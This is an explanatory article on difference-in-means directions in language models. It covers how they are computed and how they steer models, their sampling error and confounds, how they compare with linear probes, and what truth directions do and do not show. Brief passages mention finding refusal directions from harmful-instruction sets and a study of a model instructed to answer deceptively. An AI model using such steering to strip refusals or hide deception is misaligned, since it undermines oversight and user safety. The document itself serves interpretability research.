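# Difference-in-means directions in language models: how they are found, how they steer, and why they can pick the wrong neurons

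## Activations, neurons and directions in a language model

A difference-in-means direction is a vector that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity. They run the model on examples that have some property, such as true statements, and on examples that lack it, average the model's internal numbers over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. They can then use the vector to check whether a new text has the property, or add it to the model's internal state to change what the model writes. Some researchers also use the vector's individual entries to decide which neurons matter for a behaviour, but this inference is much riskier. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs.

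A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute these scores through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). A model's weights are numbers that stay fixed after training, while its activations are numbers it computes from each input.

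### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training. Each layer then adds to it twice, first through an attention block and then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) or feed-forward block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

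$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream on entering the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling before each block that, for a given input, mostly amounts to multiplying by one number.

This view of transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Researchers say a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. Attention blocks carry information from one position to another. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, they can bring what the model has computed at "Tower" to "in", where the model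 predicts the next word. MLP blocks work at each position separately.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get the logits. Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum (up to the rescaling), so we can calculate each block's direct contribution to it. A block can also affect the logits indirectly, because later blocks take what it added as part of their input.

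### What an MLP neuron does

A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP block. A single block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has input weights, which determine when it fires; an activation, which is a single number for how strongly it fires; and output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream. In the classic design, with $x$ for the stream as the block receives it,

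$$a_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in},j}\cdot x + b_j), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w_{\text{out},j},$$

leaving aside a constant term in the output. Here $b_j$ is a fixed offset and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives an illustration: the input weights of a neuron could be the sum of a direction for "Eiffel" and a direction for "Tower", and its output weights a direction for being in Paris. The neuron would then fire when both words are present and add the location.

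Most recent models, among them Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use a gated variant. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that such a neuron has two sets of input weights, and that its activation is the product

$$a_j = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},j}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},j}\cdot x),$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. (Gemma uses a similar function in its place.) The second factor can have either sign. A gated neuron can therefore have a strongly negative activation, in which case it subtracts its output vector from the stream, and it would be a mistake to regard it as switched off.

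A neuron's effect on the output depends on its output weights as well as its activation. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) calculates a neuron's direct effect on the choice between two words as its activation times the match between its output weights and the difference of the two words' unembedding vectors. For the sentence "William described this ___", neuron 383 in one MLP block raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". With different output weights, the same activation could have lowered it or had no effect.

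A neuron also doesn't necessarily promote whatever makes it fire. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to add more of the direction they detected, while those towards the end tended to remove it. If we assumed that such a late neuron promotes the concept it fires on, we would get its effect backwards.

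### Concepts as directions

An activation vector with $d$ entries is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. When researchers say that a concept is a direction $\phi$ in this space, they mean that the projection $\phi\cdot h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and that adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Word embeddings supplied the best-known early case, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". If several concepts are present at once, their directions add up:

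$$h \approx c_1\phi_1 + c_2\phi_2 + \dots,$$

with each $c_i$ giving the strength of one concept.

This is the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence favours its weak form, which covers only some concepts, over its strong form, which covers all of them. Barez and colleagues list several cases where models represent things in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings.

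These directions need not line up with individual neurons. In a hidden layer of two neurons, one concept might have the direction (1, 1) and another the direction (1, −1). Each concept then involves both neurons, and the first neuron responds identically to both concepts. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Most neurons in large language models seem to be polysemantic.

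The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced this effect in small networks trained to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the 5 most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store additional ones, which a purely linear network never did. It stored them at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and later in more complicated arrangements. Overlapping directions interfere, but rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU at the output filters out much of the remaining noise.

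It is still uncertain how far the finding carries over to large models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can also arise when there are enough neurons for every concept. This happens in the two-neuron layer above, which has only two concepts, and in work by Lecomte and others that Barez and colleagues cite. Interpreting neurons one at a time is about as hard whether or not superposition is the cause.

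### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Suppose we multiply every vector in the residual stream by a rotation matrix $R$ and adjust all the weights that read from or write to the stream to cancel the rotation. The model's outputs stay the same. *ARO* (2026) states that with RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, the equivalence is exact if the same rotation applies to the embeddings, every layer and the final unembedding. But the number in slot 512 of the stream is now a weighted sum of all the old coordinates.

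Measurements along a direction stay the same under the rotation $R$. If $\delta$ is a difference between two averages in the old coordinates, the same calculation in the new ones gives $R\delta$, and $(R\delta)\cdot(Rh) = \delta\cdot h$ for every activation $h$. However, the list of the direction's ten largest entries depends on the rotation.

In the hidden layer of an MLP block, however, the function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, so rotating the numbers before applying $\sigma$ changes what the block computes. Interpretability researchers call the coordinates of such a layer a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for such coordinates. It therefore makes sense to ask what neuron 383 of an MLP block does, but coordinate 383 of the residual stream is not a neuron, and there is no mathematical reason to expect it to mean anything. Even a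 privileged basis does not guarantee that concepts line up with individual neurons.

Trained models depart a little from this picture. Tim Dettmers found that some residual-stream coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times those of any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied these coordinates in a 200-million-parameter model. Rotating a finished model hardly affected its performance, so the model did not depend on those coordinates. The researchers suspected that the cause was Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates one coordinate at a time. A follow-up LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this suspicion with a 12-million-parameter model that was trained with plain gradient descent and showed no special coordinates.

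Ordinary models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this in the coordinates of 12 models. They matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another, using responses to 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap had the same sign in all 12 pairs, so it is real, but far too small to justify treating residual-stream coordinates as neurons.

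### Measuring a behaviour and intervening on it

To test whether a neuron contributes to a behaviour, we first need a number that measures the behaviour, called the behaviour score $M$. For the prompt "Paris is in France. TRUE or FALSE?", $M$ could be the logit of "TRUE" minus the logit of "FALSE". If these logits are 9.0 and 6.5, $M$ is 2.5.

Accuracy changes only when the model's answer flips. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures for exploratory work because they also detect components that move the model only part of the way toward a different answer. Probability is continuous, but it is not linear in the logits, so a modest rise in the logit gap can produce a large rise in probability. In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject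 looked more important when measured by probability than by the logit gap.

Ablation sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If ablating a neuron brings $M$ down from 2.5 to 1.9, the effect of the neuron on this prompt is 0.6. Activation patching replaces the activation with the value it takes on a different input, such as "Paris is in Japan. TRUE or FALSE?". Both follow one formula:

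$$\text{effect} = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{run with the replaced activation}).$$

Patching is a narrower test than setting an activation to zero, which removes everything the activation contributed. A patch between two prompts that differ only in the country changes only what depends on the country. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise patches only between examples that differ in the variable under study. With either method, testing neurons one by one takes a separate run for each, which is a good reason to look for a way of ranking them that needs less compute.

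### Information, use and control

An activation may carry information about a property, the model may use that information to produce its output, and changing the activation may change the output. These three claims need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network in which one intermediate value carries information that the output doesn't depend on. The network takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and computes the intermediate values $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights on these are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is just the middle value. The value $i+j$ can be read exactly from the first intermediate value, but ablating that value does not change the output.

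Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) chooses a task that a model can only solve with that information, confirms that the model solves it, and then removes the information to see whether performance falls. Neither outcome is quite conclusive. If performance falls, the removal may have damaged something else as well. If performance holds up, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer, as Barez and colleagues point out. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) draws a stronger conclusion from the second outcome, that a model that keeps its accuracy with the information suppressed does not need it for the task. That seems right, but the model may still use the information when it is available.

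A direction can distinguish two concepts without steering the model's behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026) give a clear example in *Representation Without Control*, which builds on a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a settled loss than after one that is still on paper. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a mean-difference direction for "settled" versus "open" in the model Gemma 3 4B. The direction distinguished the two on new prompts, including some written by another AI model. They then added it, at several strengths and with both signs, while the model chose wagers and risk levels. The median change was zero throughout, and reversing the sign did not reverse the small average shifts. The study tested only one concept at one layer of a small model, and adding the direction also barely changed how the model classified the scenarios, so it may simply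 have been a weak intervention.

A direction can steer a model without being the only place where the model represents the concept. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a single direction reliably switches the language in which models answer, across several model families. Removing that direction can strongly affect the output language but does not completely erase the language identity, so the models evidently hold that information elsewhere too.

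## How a difference-in-means direction is computed

Computing a difference-in-means direction takes only averaging and subtraction, with no training. The difficult choices are which examples to use and where in the model to record activations.

### From contrast sets to a vector

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, starts from multiple-choice questions that each test for a behaviour, such as impatience. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To make a positive example, Braun adds the letter of the impatient answer at the end. The negative example ends with the letter of the patient answer. Llama 2 7B Chat processes both texts, and Braun records the residual stream after layer 13 at the position of the answer letter. With $h(x)$ for the vector recorded on text $x$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the sizes of the two sets,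 the direction is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h(x_j^-).$$

Suppose the residual stream had only three coordinates, and the model produced (4, 1, 6) and (2, 1, 8) on two positive texts and (0, 3, 5) and (2, 1, 5) on two negative ones. The positive average is (3, 1, 7) and the negative average is (1, 2, 5), so $\delta$ = (2, −1, 2). The third coordinate is large in both sets, but its entry in $\delta$ is only 2, the difference between the two averages.

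Adding $\delta$ at its original length to the negative average gives the positive average. Many researchers instead normalise the vector to length 1, because its original length varies between layers and behaviours. Here that means dividing $\delta$ by its length, 3, to get (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) rescales each vector to the length of the average activation at its layer. The original length does not seem to predict how well a vector will steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the two across 50 behaviours.

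### Choosing the layer and the token position

The same two sets give a different vector at every layer and token position, so researchers often compute many candidates and keep one. The choice of layer can determine whether steering works. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards conscientiousness. Early layers had little effect, layer 15 helped, and some other layers made the model less conscientious. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layers 21 to 23 gave the conscientious answer a probability of 52%, compared with 85% at layers 33 to 35. But the choice hardly mattered in Qwen2.5-7B, where a randomly chosen layer did about as well on average as any selection rule.

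The most direct way to choose among the candidates is to steer with each one on prompts that weren't used to compute the vector. The final evaluation then needs a further set of prompts, because the best of 32 layers will have scored well partly by luck. Some researchers avoid these trials. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through each model, while Nguyen and colleagues score layers from activations they have already recorded. Steering at the layers chosen by their score produced the desired answer with an average probability of 78.9%, compared with 81.3% for a method that learned from trial steering. The trials raised the total running time for six traits from 8.4 to 15.9 minutes, which seems reasonable for models of this size.

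Researchers often take the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. But a trait such as altruism may show only over a whole answer, so *Persona Matters* averages the activations over all the response tokens. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does the same, and also checks that the responses differ in the trait. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each response for altruism from 0 to 100, and the study kept a pair only if the positive response scored at least 50 and the negative one less than 50.

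Some behaviours occupy only part of a response. Venhoff and colleagues wanted a direction for backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They had GPT-4o label the passages where this happens and averaged the activations over up to ten tokens of each. They included the token just before the passage because that is where the model switches.

### Matched pairs and missing negatives

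Braun's examples come in matched pairs that differ only in the answer letter. Subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same vector as subtracting the two means. In the three-coordinate example, the pairwise differences are (4, −2, 1) and (0, 0, 3), which average to (2, −1, 2). Pairing the texts the other way round would give the same average. The benefit of matching comes from the choice of texts, because whatever the two texts in a pair share tends to cancel.

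The examples in the two sets don't need to be matched. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) used 128 harmful instructions and 128 unrelated harmless ones to find a direction for refusal.

Sometimes there is no natural negative set, as with fantasy stories, which have no clear opposite. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) instead subtract the average activation over a sample of general text. This removes a large offset that a language model's activations share, which would otherwise dominate the average of any set. In GPT-2 XL, the plain averages over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories all had the same five best-matching tokens, among them "unthinkable" and "enormous". Subtracting the general average produced a fantasy vector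 that matched "enchanted" and "mystical". In GPT-J-6B, the researchers used such vectors to trigger simple tasks like naming a country's capital, and the subtraction raised accuracy at one layer from 29.2% to 45.7%.

Venhoff and colleagues subtract the average of their full dataset, which includes the positive examples. If a fraction $p$ of the dataset is positive, the overall average is $\mu_{\text{all}} = p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-$, and therefore

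$$\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. In the three-coordinate example, where half the texts are positive, it becomes (1, −0.5, 1).

### Where the method came from

The word-embedding arithmetic that takes "king" to "queen" already used the difference between two single words' vectors as a direction. Work on image generators extended this to differences between averages of many vectors. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016), following Larsen and colleagues, subtracted the average internal vector for many unsmiling faces from the average for many smiling ones. Adding this "smile vector" to another face's internal vector made the generator draw that face smiling. White also detected smiles by taking the dot product of the smile vector with a face's internal vector.

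In 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters steered the text of language models by adding vectors to activations, but they found those vectors by optimisation. Finding vectors by subtracting activations became common in 2023. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the main methods from this period. Activation Addition subtracts the activations for a single pair of prompts. Inference-Time Intervention selects the attention heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones and shifts each along its own mean difference. Representation Engineering takes the first principal component of the pairwise differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs, as Braun does. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used a difference in means to find a direction for refusal, and many later papers build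 on this result.

By 2026 this was the default method for steering, and Nguyen and colleagues call it the "dominant recipe". *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) notes that almost all steering methods need contrasting examples of some kind. Newer methods often keep the subtraction but modify it. For instance, Pham and colleagues first expand the activations into a space with more dimensions, then subtract.

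### Sampling error

The two averages come from a limited number of examples, so the computed vector $\hat\delta$ differs from the $\delta$ that unlimited examples would give. Suppose the examples are independent and the activations in both sets vary around their averages with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. An average over $n$ examples then has covariance $\Sigma/n$. The errors of the two averages are independent, so their covariances add, and the expected squared length of the total error is the sum of the diagonal entries, or trace:

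$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\delta-\delta\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right).$$

If a residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and each set has 100 examples, then the trace of the covariance matrix is 4,096. The expected squared error is 4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 82, so the error has a length of about 9. The typical error in any one coordinate is only 0.14, but the squared errors add up across all 4,096 coordinates.

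Suppose the true difference has length 9, about the same as the error. In so many dimensions, a random error is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so by Pythagoras the computed vector has a length of about $\sqrt{81+82} \approx 12.8$. Its cosine similarity with the true direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is about 9/12.8, or 0.7. The cosine would be 0.89 with 400 examples a side, 0.95 with 1,000, and only 0.1 with a single unmatched pair.

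Enlarging just one set reduces the error only up to a point. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study the common situation in which concept examples are scarce but random comparison examples are plentiful. They hold the concept examples fixed and prove that the remaining variance is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/N$ for $N$ random examples. This variance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but the error from the concept examples remains. With 50 positive examples in the case above, even an unlimited negative set would leave an error of length 9.

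Matched pairs can reduce the noise. If the two activations in each pair have a correlation of 0.8 in every coordinate, the squared error falls to a fifth, and 100 pairs give a cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.7 for unmatched examples.

This may help explain why real vectors converge faster than the unmatched calculation suggests. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed vectors from random subsets of 500 pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures slightly overstate how close the vectors are to the true direction, because the full set includes each subset. Under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.90 in this test corresponds to about 0.87 with the true direction. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) measured steering results instead and also found that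 they began to converge beyond about 100 examples.

### Unwanted differences between the sets

More examples reduce sampling error, but they do nothing about a systematic difference between the sets. Suppose that being about sport shifts a text's activation by a vector $\tau$, whichever set the text belongs to. If a fraction $p_+$ of the positive texts and $p_-$ of the negative texts are about sport, then

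$$\delta = \delta_{\text{concept}} + (p_+ - p_-)\,\tau.$$

If 90% of the texts in one set are about sport and 50% in the other, the difference-in-means vector contains 0.4 times the sport direction, however many texts we collect. Differences in length, writing style or format enter the vector in the same way. Pham and colleagues took their harmful and harmless instructions from different collections, so any difference in style between those collections would also enter their refusal vector.

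White's smile vector had this problem. In the photographs, 35% of the smiling people were men, compared with 48% of the unsmiling ones. The vector therefore pointed slightly away from male features, and using it to remove a smile also made the face look more masculine. White duplicated some photographs until both sets had the same mix of men and women, which removed the effect.

Balance also matters when the questions have fixed answers. In the persona questions that Nguyen and colleagues use, the answer that shows the trait is "Yes" for 350 questions and "No" for the other 350. Each pairwise difference includes the difference between those two words, but its sign depends on which answer shows the trait, so these terms cancel in the average. If "Yes" had always shown the trait, the vector would have contained a general preference for saying yes.

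*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where this cancellation fails. The model has to say whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and the contrast sets are the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong. If most of the mistakes are on contradictions, the vector mainly captures the difference between the two labels, and adding it pushes the model towards one label whatever the question. One remedy is to balance the right and wrong answers within each class.

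Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much topic imbalance harms mean-difference vectors. They computed vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from sets deliberately skewed so that about 90% of the examples came from one topic group. The skewed vectors had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and their steering score was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.565 for the vectors from the natural mix. Removing the topic component from the skewed vectors raised their score to 0.583, so that component was evidently responsible for the drop.

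That repair requires knowing which topic to remove. The researchers' own method needs no topic labels, but it does need examples of several other concepts. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions where the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. It scored 0.543 in the skewed test. It also outperformed the ordinary difference in means in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers tried.

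Balancing the examples in advance gets harder as the list of unwanted properties grows. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021), which trains classifiers to find directions in an image generator, aims for equal numbers of examples in every combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations. Researchers also can't balance a property they haven't thought of. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) computed a mean difference for a small model's refusals to answer factual questions, and found that the difference also reflected the questions' topics and how recent their subject matter was.

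Matched pairs can help remove the influence of an unwanted property even when nobody has labelled it. White computed a vector for blur from labelled photographs, but the labellers tended to call dark photographs blurry, so subtracting the vector made faces brighter as well as sharper. The dataset had no brightness labels, so White could not use them to balance the sets. Instead, White artificially blurred a large set of photographs and subtracted the average for the originals from the average for the blurred copies. The new vector sharpened faces without brightening them.

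## What the direction captures, and how it differs from a classifier's weights

Researchers can also train a linear classifier, which interpretability researchers call a linear probe, on the two sets of activations. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. The weights also form a vector, but they are trained to tell the two sets apart as accurately as possible, while the difference-in-means direction is just one average minus the other. The two vectors can point in very different directions, and a coordinate can even be positive in one and negative in the other.

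### Two directions from the same activations

The classic linear classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936. It scores an activation $x$ by the dot product $w\cdot x$, with

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each set. If both sets follow normal distributions with this covariance, no other classifier is more accurate. Most probes use logistic regression, which fits the weights so that the score predicts the probability of each label. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that with unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression finds the same direction as Fisher's formula.

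Suppose there are two coordinates, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and that $\delta = (2, 1)$. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1.2\\-0.6\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second coordinate is higher on average in the positive set, yet the classifier gives it a negative weight. If the negative set's average is at the origin, then among examples whose first coordinate is 2, the second coordinate averages 1 for positive examples and 1.6 for negative ones. The negative examples average higher because noise raised their first coordinate to 2, and noise that raises the first coordinate usually raises the second as well. So once we know the first coordinate, a high second coordinate is evidence that the example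 is negative.

When the two sets are the same size, the discriminant classifies 87% of examples correctly, compared with 84% for the first coordinate alone and 81% for scoring by $\delta\cdot x$. The discriminant's second weight is proportional to $1 - 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so it would be zero at a correlation of 0.5 and positive below that. Changing the noise changes the classifier's weights but leaves $\delta$ at (2, 1).

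### Reading a signal out

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and assumed that the sensors with large weights were picking up the activity of interest. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second sensor removes the heartbeat. The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second sensor records none of the signal.

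Haufe and colleagues call the weights that read a signal out an extraction filter, and the trace that the signal leaves on the sensors an activation pattern. They prove that a single filter $w$ corresponds to the pattern

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the recordings together. Applied to Fisher's discriminant, this formula gives back the difference in means. In the two-coordinate example, it turns (2, −1) into a multiple of (2, 1). The filter and the pattern coincide if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is rare in real data.

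The researchers also simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors, in which a strong distractor overlapped with the signal at some sensors. The weights from logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, depending on the penalty for large weights (regularisation). The patterns computed from those weights reached 0.96 to 0.99, and so did the covariance between each sensor and the label. For a yes-or-no label, that covariance is $\delta$ multiplied by a constant. Dividing each sensor's covariance by that sensor's standard deviation lowered the correlation to 0.87, because the distractor had inflated the variance of some sensors that also carried the signal.

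The gap between a probe's weights and its pattern is large in language models too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the vectors for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The pattern and the difference in means had a median cosine similarity of 0.99, but the weights and the pattern had a median of only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also varied more when each probe was trained on five overlapping portions of the data. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means.

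An activation pattern also highlights any other process correlated with the one under study, as Haufe and colleagues point out, so it still doesn't identify causes. A topic imbalance enters $\delta$ in much the same way.

### Directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark made the best-known case for using the difference in means instead of a probe's weights. They collected simple, plainly true or false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", along with negated versions. They also used a dataset of non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, to check whether a supposed truth direction merely tracked how plausible a text was.

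Their argument against logistic regression resembles the example above. Suppose a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along two directions that are not at right angles. If the feature varies independently of truth, it averages out of $\delta$, which then points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the feature.

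Marks and Tegmark then used the vectors to change how Llama 2 models labelled statements about Spanish translations. The prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. They added the vector to the residual stream around the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, at positions they had found to matter using activation patching. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones (or the reverse). They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches without labels for a direction that separates statements from their negations.

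| Training statements | Vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
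| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

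The difference in means beat logistic regression in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Its advantage was large in the 13-billion-parameter model and mostly small in the 70-billion-parameter one. However, the three methods trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

However, the vectors had different lengths. The researchers scaled each one so that adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that probe's own score. For the difference in means, the scaled vector is $\delta$ itself. For a weight vector $w$, it is the projection of $\delta$ onto $w$, whose length is that of $\delta$ times the cosine between them. If the cosine was around 0.3, as in the probes described earlier, the logistic-regression vector was only about 0.3 times as long as $\delta$, which may explain some of its weaker effect.

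The last two rows of the table also cast doubt on the idea that these vectors represent truth. In the smaller model, the vector for the difference between likely and unlikely text turned false answers into true ones with a score of 0.70, although it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations also tend to be probable text (the correlation is 0.95), but they leave the question open.

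Difference in means and logistic regression seem about equally good at reading truth in unfamiliar conditions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to Bob's hard ones. The difference in means recovered 69% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, logistic regression 68%, and Fisher's discriminant 60%. Logistic regression did best, at 75%, when it received the activations for both possible answers. Fisher's discriminant may have done worst here because its correction for noise depends on the training data.

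In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) challenge the 2023 intervention results most directly. They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They intervened just before the end of a statement, such as after "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The difference in means had the weakest effect of the four directions they tested, at 0.155 on their standardised scale. A support vector machine, another kind of trained classifier, did somewhat better. A method called TTPD reached 0.411, and their own method, which learns from every token in a statement, reached 0.439.

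This does not show that averaging is a bad way to find a direction, because TTPD is closely related to the difference in means. TTPD uses regression to fit the activations from each statement's truth label, while also accounting for whether the statement is negated. With the truth label alone, the same regression would give exactly $\delta$. The test also differs from Marks and Tegmark's, since the model had to complete a statement instead of judging a finished one.

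Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also argue that $\delta$ is limited in what it can represent. Some of their statements were about invented places, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and so were neither true nor false as far as a model could know. Probes based on the difference in means often labelled these true or false with confidence. When they trained separate directions for "true" and "false", the two were far from exact opposites, so a single vector from false to true cannot capture this structure.

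In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) test how much a model's behaviour depends on a direction that separates true from false statements well. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and computed the TTPD direction at layer 20. Its AUROC was 0.98, meaning that a random true statement scored higher than a random false one 98% of the time. Removing the direction from the residual stream changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so it had a real effect, but most answers did not depend on it at this layer.

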